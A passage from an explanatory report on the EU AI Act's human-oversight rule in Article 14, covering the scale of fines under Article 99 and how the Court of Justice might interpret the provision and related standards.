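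Fines under Article 99 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover (Lewis Silkin, 2026), whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. A bank with a turnover of €2 billion that assigned an unqualified overseer could face a fine of up to €60 million, while a software company with a turnover of €4 million that breached Article 14 could face at most €120,000. Neither fine is possible before December 2027.

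The Court of Justice has the final word on what the Act means, and it has not yet ruled on Article 14. A question could reach it when a company challenges a fine in a national court, or when an applicant sues and the judge asks the Court how to read "natural persons". The Court can also interpret harmonised standards, as it held in *James Elliott Construction* in 2016, so a definition of "designated persons" in the standard would not bind it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect the Court to rely heavily on the parties' evidence about automation bias, because it is reluctant to establish facts itself. In past cases with uncertain science, it has looked at the experts' credentials and fields, and whether they worked for public or private institutions.
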